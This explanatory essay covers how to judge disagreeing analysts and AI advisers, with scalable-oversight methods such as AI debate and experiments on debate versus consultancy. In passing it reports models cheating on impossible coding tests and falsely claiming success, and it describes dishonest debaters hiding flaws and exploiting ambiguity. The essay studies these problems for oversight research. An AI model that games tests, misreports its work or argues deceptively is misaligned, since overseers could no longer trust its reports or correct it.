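The role of political views is still in dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the same experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* and found that teams in favour of immigration produced more positive estimates than teams against it. Five research design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. They argued that the original analysis had hidden this effect by controlling for the choices through which ideology worked. However, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* reports that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted the theory, and that the effect was no longer statistically significant once those teams were included. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that politics explains why analysts disagree, though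 it is still good evidence that competent analysts can disagree widely.

### Team B

In 1976 the American government set up a competition between its own analysts and outsiders over estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that the official estimates were understating the growth of those forces. George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let three groups of outsiders examine the underlying data. Two groups studied technical questions and one studied Soviet objectives. Together they became known as Team B, and the government's analysts as Team A. According to a CIA memo, the teams criticised each other's drafts face to face, revised them, and presented their views to the heads of the intelligence agencies.

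The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) judged the A-B Team exercise by its procedure and did not try to decide who was right. It found that the two technical groups had contributed constructively through real give and take. It called the outcome of the group on Soviet objectives "predetermined" because the group represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. It also found that the agencies had sent fairly junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents, and that someone had leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

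Three senators added separate views, in which they disagreed on the basic question of how to judge such advice. Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team formed to challenge the official view would naturally disagree with it, and that the challenge forced complacent committees to face weak points in their arguments. Malcolm Wallop rejected the committee's whole approach. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can judge it without deciding what is true.

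Some of Team B's predictions could later be checked. It had predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers able to reach the United States by 1984, but the Soviet Union had deployed only 235, according to *It’s Time to Bench ‘Team B’*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of Team B, says that a CIA review in 1989 found that the agency had "substantially overestimated" the Soviet threat every year from 1974 to 1986. If so, Team B was pushing up estimates that were already too high. In Team B's defence, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical faults Team B identified, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation, persist in American intelligence.

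Wallop was right that a sound procedure does not guarantee accuracy. But nobody in 1978 could know how many bombers the Soviet Union would have in 1984, and even a count could not fully settle what Soviet leaders intended to do with them. The committee could immediately establish that the people who chose the team had largely determined its conclusion. That was a good reason to give the report less weight, although it did not prove the report wrong.

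### Choosing the option that fails least badly

Competing analyses may leave a council with several forecasts and no way to choose between them. In robust decision-making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start by working out how each option would perform under each forecast. They usually run a computer model through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, but a table with three shows the idea. The invented figures below are the town's total costs over fifty years, in millions of pounds, including construction, buyouts and flood damage.

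| Option | Slow sea-level rise | Moderate rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher wall | 45 | 70 | 160 | 65 |
| Retreat now | 90 | 90 | 95 | 45 |
| Retreat in stages | 60 | 75 | 115 | 20 |

Regret is the extra cost of an option compared with the best option for the same future. If $C(a,s)$ is the cost of option $a$ in future $s$, then

$$R(a,s) = C(a,s) - \min_b C(b,s).$$

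If the sea rises fast, the wall costs £160 million and immediate retreat costs £95 million, so the wall's regret is £65 million. Retreat in stages is not the cheapest option in any of the three futures, but it costs at most £20 million more than the cheapest. A council that wants to avoid the worst mistakes would choose it.

A conventional analyst would give each future a probability and choose the option with the lowest average cost. With probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for slow, moderate and fast rise, the wall is cheapest, at £66.5 million against £71.5 million for staged retreat. With probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, staged retreat is cheaper by £1 million. If experts cannot agree whether a fast rise has a 10% or a 20% chance, the council can use the regret table to decide without settling that question.

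The people who choose which futures to include in the table can influence its result as much as those who set the probabilities. For example, an adviser could add a fourth future with an extreme rise in sea level, in which the wall costs £300 million, staged retreat £200 million and immediate retreat £100 million. Staged retreat would have a regret of £100 million in that future, and immediate retreat would then have the lowest maximum regret. The table also leaves out any costs the analyst couldn't price, such as the loss of a neighbourhood.

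In practice, analysts use the bad cases to improve the options. They might find that staged retreat fails only when the sea rises fast and the council is slow to buy houses. The council could then agree in advance to speed up the purchases if the tide gauge passes a certain level. It would still be taking small steps, as Lindblom proposed, but it would already have decided what would justify the next one.

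### Are many AI analysts better than one?

Most of these methods carry over to AI advisers, because they examine the work rather than its author. An overseer can look for Majone's pitfalls in a model's brief and ask whether the brief widened or narrowed the range of options. Comparing independent analysts is harder with AI, because copies of one model are not independent of each other.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) measured how much copies of an AI model differ. They gave 150 AI agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, the same stock-market data and six hypotheses. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas a similar study with 164 human teams had taken about 27 person-years. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen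 by about 4.6%.

However, the agents explored fewer approaches than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line by the same basic method, and none used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen. Gao and Xiao note that the agents' instructions may have encouraged this. The two models also differed from each other. For market efficiency, every Opus agent used one type of measure, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. A council that reran only Opus would have seen no disagreement about that choice, so using models from different families is worth the small extra effort.

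Written reviews by other agents left the spread of the agents' results almost unchanged. After reading the five top-rated reports, many agents copied them. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. An overseer should therefore collect each model's analysis before any of them sees the others' work, and treat later agreement with suspicion.

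Whoever writes an AI's instructions has much of the power that the organisers of Team B had. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports about 5,000 analyses run with four models on three datasets. Some prompts described the hypothesis as implausible, and others encouraged the model to search for results that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging prompt than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses written under the most encouraging prompt, compared with 23% under a neutral one, but the prompts still shifted the results among the analyses it approved. A department could run a hundred analyses and publish only the one it liked, so reviewers need to see the prompts and all the runs.

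Cheap analysis can also reveal free choices that are not visible in a single study. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the choices that could have been made in a published paper's analysis, a second agent reject the invalid ones, and others run and check the remaining combinations. They did this for ten papers, at a median cost of $56 each. The share of valid analyses that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of a main published result ranged from 0% to 78%. These figures depend on the agents' judgement of what is valid, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating them as verdicts on the papers. The list of choices is still useful for a human reviewer to examine.

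The professional bodies that Majone thought helped to maintain the standards of the craft have no power over an AI adviser, because it has no career to lose. The Senate committee could also interview people from both teams about why they had acted as they did. A government can, however, keep a complete transcript of an AI adviser's work, whereas most human analysts leave a less complete record.

An AI's lack of a career may matter less for accuracy than it seems. Tetlock's experts had careers and reputations, and they were still overconfident. Fear for a career can make advice more careful, but it can also make it too vague to be wrong. Wallop complained that officials hedged their estimates so that, whatever happened, they could point to a paragraph that had been right.

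The loss matters more for choices that evidence cannot settle. If an official decides that future residents should count almost as much as present ones, voters can ask who gave the official that authority. A model can make the same choice by using a 1% discount rate, but then an elected councillor has to accept or change it, and can do so only if the brief points it out.

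## How are debate and other scalable-oversight methods meant to work?

Scalable-oversight methods are meant to help people judge AI work they may not fully understand. The Senate committee that examined Team B could read and understand the estimates it was judging, but a council may be unable to follow everything in an AI adviser's analysis, especially if the adviser ran hundreds of versions of it overnight. In debate, the method with the most developed theory, a second AI system looks for faults in the first one's work, and a person judges only the point on which the two finally disagree.

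### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot check directly. The game has five steps:

1. A person puts a question to two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
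4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They leave out other considerations, such as the beaches. If both are skilled, each picks the argument most likely to win, so the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they left out. Similarly, an amateur who cannot judge the moves in a professional game of Go can still count the final score and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

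Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a dishonest debater will usually lose to an honest one, and training should make both debaters honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may be true of some questions and false of others.

After training, the system can answer without a debate, but an overseer could also stage one about a particular brief. Suppose the council does this with the sea-wall brief, with Alice defending retreat and Bob defending the higher wall. Alice claims that the wall would cost £40 million, and Bob says that £30 million would be enough. Alice explains that the other £10 million is for new foundations. Bob cites a survey that found the existing foundations sound, and Alice replies that the surveyors inspected only the northern half. The judge opens the survey, finds the map of the inspected stretch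 and sees that Alice is right, which takes five minutes and requires no knowledge of engineering.

Bob could have attacked any part of Alice's case. If he is a strong debater and chose the weakest part, Alice's success there is some evidence that the rest is sound, but it is very little evidence if he is a poor debater. The rules also let Bob win by exposing one flaw, even if Alice's other points are good. A well-prepared Alice would therefore claim no more than the recommendation needs, as in Majone's *a fortiori* argument. For example, she might argue that retreat is the better choice even if the wall costs only £30 million.

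### How far can a weak judge reach?

Computer scientists classify problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, a rough definition of "feasible", if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The class NP contains problems, such as sudoku, whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in many board games. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

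Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The same judge, checking the work of a single adviser, can reach only NP. Let $q$ be the question, $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ the debaters' statements and $H$ the judge's verdict. Alice has a winning case if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \dots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

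Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can respond with another statement, and so on until the judge says yes.

The proof relies on repeatedly halving the disputed claim. Suppose Alice says that buying 256 homes would cost £60 million, and Bob says the total is wrong. Alice has to give a separate total for each half of the list, and the two must add up to £60 million. If the original total was false, at least one of the new totals is false too, and Bob can point to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after eight rounds they are arguing about a single home, so the judge only has to look up one valuation.

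Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to inspect. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob either accepts it or points to one wrong step. For a calculation of $s$ simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is about 23 bits for a million operations.

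These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues describe their result as an analogy, and they found a gap that matters for flood models, which may draw each year's storms at random. A dishonest debater could choose a severe but believable storm for every one of fifty years. The whole sequence would be extremely unlikely, but narrowing the debate to a single year would not reveal this, because each year's storm would be believable on its own.

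### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which human debaters argued about physics problems before human judges. Dishonest debaters often used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers addressed this with cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. If Alice says that retreat will save "the town" money, Bob can ask a saved copy whether "the town" includes renters. In theory, cross-examination extends debate to a larger class of problems, called NEXP.

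The researchers found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that both debaters know must exist but neither can locate. Their simplest example is a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test proves the number has factors, but a dishonest debater can still claim that it has none below some value $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor, and no known method does that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

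The same problem could arise with a flood model. Bob might know that Alice's model is wrong because it contradicts last winter's tides, yet be unable to find the mistake among thousands of lines of code. He can then tell the judge only that there is an error somewhere, which a dishonest Bob could also say about a sound model. Long arguments often do contain an error, even when they are honest. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

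*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes one response, a form of debate that an honest debater can win with limited computing power. However, debaters must write out the full argument in steps a person could judge, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role in debate. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a claim a person can judge. Alice earns a reward for predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and she earns more when the errors are bigger.

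Suppose Alice has made ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. Alice cannot find a large error in his estimates, so Bob can win without finding the flaw.

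However, Bob can also defeat some honest arguments by doubting many of their steps. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the supporting claims. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, that majority would remain even if a sixth of all the studies proved worthless. If only 50 of 99 studies find that it works, one bad study is enough to reverse the majority. The protocol rejects fragile arguments like this even when they are correct. The 2026 revision of the paper fixes an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

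*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest protocol. One debater, Bob, can win at once by showing that the argument of the other, Alice, is too fragile. Otherwise, Bob picks one of her supporting claims to pursue. The paper's running example is an AI agent doing social-science research, which is close to policy analysis. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a modelling assumption, when most do not. She must then have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it. Checking one of those papers at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a misdescribed one, and ten independent checks would expose the lie about 94% of the time.

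That chance shrinks as the debate goes deeper. If every claim splits in the same way and three levels separate the question from anything a person can judge, a single run catches the lie with probability $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64. It would take about 190 runs to be 95% sure of catching it. This is still far less work than checking everything, since 99 papers at each of three levels would mean almost a million claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it only asks human judges for their verdicts, so any substantial improvement has to come from knowing something about how people judge.

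Arguments about close policy choices will often fail the stability test. In the town's case, raising the chance of a fast rise in sea level from 10% to 20% made staged retreat cheaper on average than the higher wall. An argument for either option that rests on this probability is fragile, and the protocol would probably reject it. The council would be right to distrust such an argument, but it would still have to decide how to respond to the rising sea.

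### When the judge is wrong

All these protocols are shortcuts through a much larger procedure, $M$, which splits a question into everything it depends on, has people judge each of the smallest questions, and combines their answers. Running the full procedure, written $M(H)$ where $H$ is the human judgement it uses, might take millions of human answers, so debate follows one path through it. The theorems show when that path leads to the same answer as the full procedure. They assume that the full procedure's answer would be safe to act on.

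Random errors do little harm to this assumption, because $M$ can ask several people the same question. A bias that everybody shares is much worse. If most people overrate the protection they get from a large, visible wall, asking a thousand of them will not correct the error, and even a perfectly played debate will reproduce it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate may amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. Judges who change their minds when someone points out a bias would get better answers than they could reach alone, but those who enjoy having the bias confirmed would get worse ones.

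In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Their argument has "good human input" as one of its key assumptions. It also requires evidence that the debaters did not hold back good arguments during training to avoid learning to use them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

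One proposed rule change would tolerate a limited amount of shared error by letting Bob overrule the human answers, but only on a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. Alice could then win only with an argument that still holds whichever small fraction of the answers is wrong. A case for the wall would fail if it depended on a single popular belief, but it would have a better chance if it also drew on tide records, insurance claims and engineers' quotes.

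The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet but on most of the strange questions that trained debaters steer them towards. Estimating $\varepsilon$ also seems to require an answer key. An overseer could compare ordinary judges with a larger panel that has more time and expertise, but this would miss any error the panel shares. Including members of the extended peer community on the panel could help, because a fisherman and a hydrologist are less likely to share a mistake than two hydrologists are.

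Judging errors may do still more damage during training. Earlier theory mostly covered whether a judge could check an answer, and ignored how the debaters would learn to give it, according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's model, the debaters see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. The paper constructs cases in which learners with a perfect judge need make no more than $d$ mistakes, but $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to $d \times k$. These are worst cases, so they do not show what would happen with real models, but they do show that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time will not necessarily train a system that is wrong only about 1% of the time.

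### A point that no judge can settle as fact

Now suppose Bob accepts the £40 million and attacks the discount rate instead. Alice used 1%, which makes flood damage fifty years from now count heavily. Bob says people alive today should not pay so much to protect people who will probably be richer. Alice replies that nobody knows whether they will be richer. The judge can look at growth forecasts, which help a little. Bob then narrows the dispute further by arguing that even if future residents are as well off as present ones, their losses should count for less because the council's first duty is to the people it serves now. Alice says losing a home is equally harmful to a person whenever they were born.

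The debate has separated a forecast about incomes from a question about what people owe one another, but the judge has no survey that could settle the second question. Two equally careful and well-informed judges could declare different winners. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, alongside problems such as biased judgement and limited attention.

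Debate theorists have two answers to this. One is that the debate's verdict represents what a reflective judge would conclude. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines the right answer for such purposes as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and help avoiding their own biases, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A verdict for Alice would then be a prediction that the judge, after long reflection, would want future residents to count almost as much as present ones.

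This gives the verdict a meaning, but the council still has to decide whose reflection matters. The paper mostly discusses one person's values, because that problem is already hard, and predicts that people and cultures will still disagree even at reflective equilibrium. A retired homeowner on the seafront and a young renter two streets back might each think about the discount rate for years and disagree more than they did at the start.

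The other answer is that the system should stop and return the question to people for deliberation. The same paper says the system can do this, or look for an action that is reasonable on every view, if it recognises that a choice depends on a disagreement between people. The paper regards inaction as a fallback that is usually available and hopefully safe. It is doubtful that inaction is safe for the town, since each year of deliberation passes without a higher wall or a retreat.

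The council does not have to delay the whole decision. Alice could report that retreat is better at any discount rate below 3% and the wall is better at any rate above it, and leave the choice of rate to the councillors. She could win with this report under the original rules of debate, because Irving and colleagues want judges to favour a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. To defeat the report, Bob would have to show that one option is better at every rate a reasonable person might choose. The judge would need to be strict, because debaters who could win by pleading ignorance about everything would be useless as advisers.

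Handing the question back to councillors suits a public body better, because they have the authority to choose a discount rate and an AI system does not. A prediction of what residents would think after hearing the arguments could still help councillors prepare for the vote, but could not replace it. Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgements from their safety case. That is sensible for a research agent, but it would rule out much of what a council wants to ask.

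### Splitting the question without an opponent

Other methods also break a hard question into easier ones, but without having two systems argue. In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, a person who cannot answer a question splits it into sub-questions. Copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system is then trained to give the combined answer directly. The improved system can help with harder questions, and the process repeats.

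For the sea wall, an official might ask separately about construction costs, flood damage, buyouts and rehousing, then combine the answers. The official has to think of the right sub-questions. If nobody asks about renters, training on the resulting answers will not add their losses to the analysis. In debate, Bob has a motive to mention the renters if their losses would defeat Alice's case. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained a system to pick questions that expose inconsistencies.

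In recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on evaluation tasks they can supervise, then use those assistants to help them judge the work of a more capable system. One assistant might check the council's flood statistics while another traces the sources of its cost estimates. The official still decides whether the brief is good, and the adviser is trained on that verdict.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to using any of these methods on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. The first is that when a question is split into smaller ones, some of them will still require judgements that experts disagree about. Splitting remains useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true. The second is that the answers are hard to combine, because uncertain answers are often uncertain for the same reason.

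Suppose five analyses all favour retreat, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. But if half of each analysis's risk comes from the same sheltered tide gauge, that chance is at least 1 in 10, because one bad set of readings would make all five wrong. A judge who assessed each analysis's reliability perfectly, but separately, could still underestimate the chance that all five are wrong by a factor of about 300.

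Some dependencies, such as a shared gauge, are easy to spot, but an assumption that five copies of a model all picked up in training may go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing what engineers do when they write safety cases, which is to draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on which. Asking a model to pick the few most important studies would simplify the network, but the council would then have to trust the model's choice.

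### Training on easier questions

A developer could instead train an adviser on questions with known answers and hope that its good judgement generalises, or carries over, to questions without them. An adviser might learn from thousands of flood forecasts that can be checked within a week, then apply what it learned to forecasts for the next fifty years. People do something similar when they promote an official who has handled small decisions well.

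But nobody can directly check whether the skill carried over, because that would require marking the answers to the hard questions. Bowkis and colleagues add that good results on fuzzy tasks such as writing offer little reassurance, since people can tell good writing from bad and so can reliably train models on it. Developers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a better way to evaluate the hard task, for which scalable oversight is the leading candidate.

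Training an AI system on an easier task can be a poor substitute for training it on the intended one, even when the two look closely related. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, but who instead trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty reliably, the training may not help. Similarly, an adviser trained to predict economists' votes could become very good at that without getting better at judging what the town should do.

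The adviser also has to stay skilled when it moves from training to real use. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this, because developers can keep training it on real cases. That would work for weekly flood forecasts, but for the choice between the wall and retreat, developers would wait decades for a result to train on.

### Mistakes that survive review

The central claim of Bowkis and colleagues is that a plan to let AI systems take over AI safety research could go badly wrong even if no system tries to sabotage the work. The research would end in an overall judgement of whether the next AI system is safe to release, and that judgement could look convincing while containing errors that no reviewer had noticed.

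People make such errors too, but the paper gives several reasons why an AI system's errors may be harder to find. Training on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that people notice. Some mistakes will be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI system testing whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. AI systems can also produce far more work than people can read, with more hidden connections between its parts, and may eventually use arguments that no person can follow.

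The first of these reasons applies directly to policy advice. If officials reward briefs that look thorough, training will soon eliminate invented citations like those in Deloitte's report, because anyone can look them up. It will do much less to remove a doubtful assumption about soil or tide gauges that the officials share. The briefs would then contain fewer errors, and those left would be harder to find.

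The paper makes an argument but does not measure how often such errors escape review. Its examples from current systems are mostly errors that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. These figures show that models can misreport their work on hard tasks, but they cannot show how many subtler errors reviewers missed.

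Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has often recovered from shared mistakes because later experiments exposed them. They doubt that safety research can rely on this, since a dangerous system, once released, could cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the error. Policy questions vary in how easily mistakes can be corrected. A ministry that adopts a poor arithmetic course can notice falling marks and replace the course the next year, so it can tolerate an adviser whose errors sometimes survive review. The council would find it much harder to correct a mistake after demolishing the seafront.

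## Has debate helped judges in experiments, and would that carry over to policy?

Researchers can test whether an opposing AI system helps a judge catch errors if they know the right answers. In the usual experiment, a judge who doesn't know the answer decides a debate, and the researchers count how often the judge is right. They compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They normally make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance.

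### Early experiments and hidden texts

Early results depended on what the judge could see. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Khan and colleagues got a similar result with AI debaters. They also reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone consultant was more persuasive.

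Kenton and colleagues extended the tests in 2024 to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) think some of the early gains came from debaters showing the judge hidden evidence rather than helping the judge check an argument. A council can open any document behind the sea-wall brief, but nobody on it will read them all, so a debater who points to the right page of a survey could still help a good deal.

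### COVID-19 and climate claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose questions on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks.

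Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, spent three rounds with either two opposing debaters or one consultant, and then answered again. The judge could ask questions, and the AI systems had relevant sources to cite. The AI systems all ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after the three rounds, across 448 debates and 448 consultations.

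| Judges' beliefs | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change to those about COVID-19. It reports that judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy across the two subjects. The top of that range comes from the COVID-19 claims, on which debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges.

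These margins reflect the effects of both debate and consultancy. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The margin was bigger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points, while it raised the sceptics' by 5. Mainstream judges started with the right answer and abandoned it in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debate sessions. The sceptics' margin was not statistically significant, and chance could also explain the difference between the two groups.

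Debate gave judges a better sense of how much they knew than consultancy, in which they talked to a single consultant. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

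A council's real alternative to debate is an adviser that tries to be right, not one that argues for a falsehood half the time. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how such an adviser would do. When the consultant argued for the truth, judges ended up right about 84% of the time, and when it argued for a falsehood, about 37%. If the consultant is right with probability $p$ and judges react to it in the same way, their accuracy is

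$$0.84p + 0.37(1-p).$$

This exceeds the 70.1% that judges reached with debate once $p$ is above about 0.7. A good adviser should be right more often than that on claims that scientific papers have already settled. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate protects people from an unreliable adviser, but poor evidence that it would improve on a fairly reliable one.

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. Those told to imitate the background and beliefs of particular participants were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions. That is an advantage on factual questions, but spotting false claims better than a renter does would not make an AI imitation of that renter a reliable source on what the renter wants.

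### A newer test with 507 people

Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters (two copies of Claude Opus 4.5) and ten scientific topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, and each person judged one debate or consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

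The judges in the debate group gained 16 points, but they began below the 50% expected from guessing, so anything that made them reconsider might have moved them up towards 50%. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. In a group that small, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

When several people judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, minorities gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, which modestly supports the mixed reviews that Funtowicz and Ravetz recommend.

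Debate helped AI judges less consistently than human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. An overseer who wants to use a cheaper model as the judge therefore cannot assume that the results for human judges apply to that model.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues studied why debate helps some AI judges and not others. They gave a strong model a programming or logic problem. In the debate condition, a copy of that model read the answer and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison, called open consultancy, the strong model defended its own answer without a critic. Neither condition required a model to argue against its own assessment, so this is a fairer test than comparing debate with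 a consultant that is wrong by design.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky et al., 2026) scores judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 61% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because it never catches a mistake. Elasky and colleagues also reported plain accuracy after a reader objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. The table gives debate's gain over consultancy on both measures, in percentage points.

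| Task | Strong model and its judge | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +0.6 |

Only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. The gains came mostly from judges who stopped approving wrong answers. Their size also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points.

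Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the top three pairings and failed in the other two. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established.

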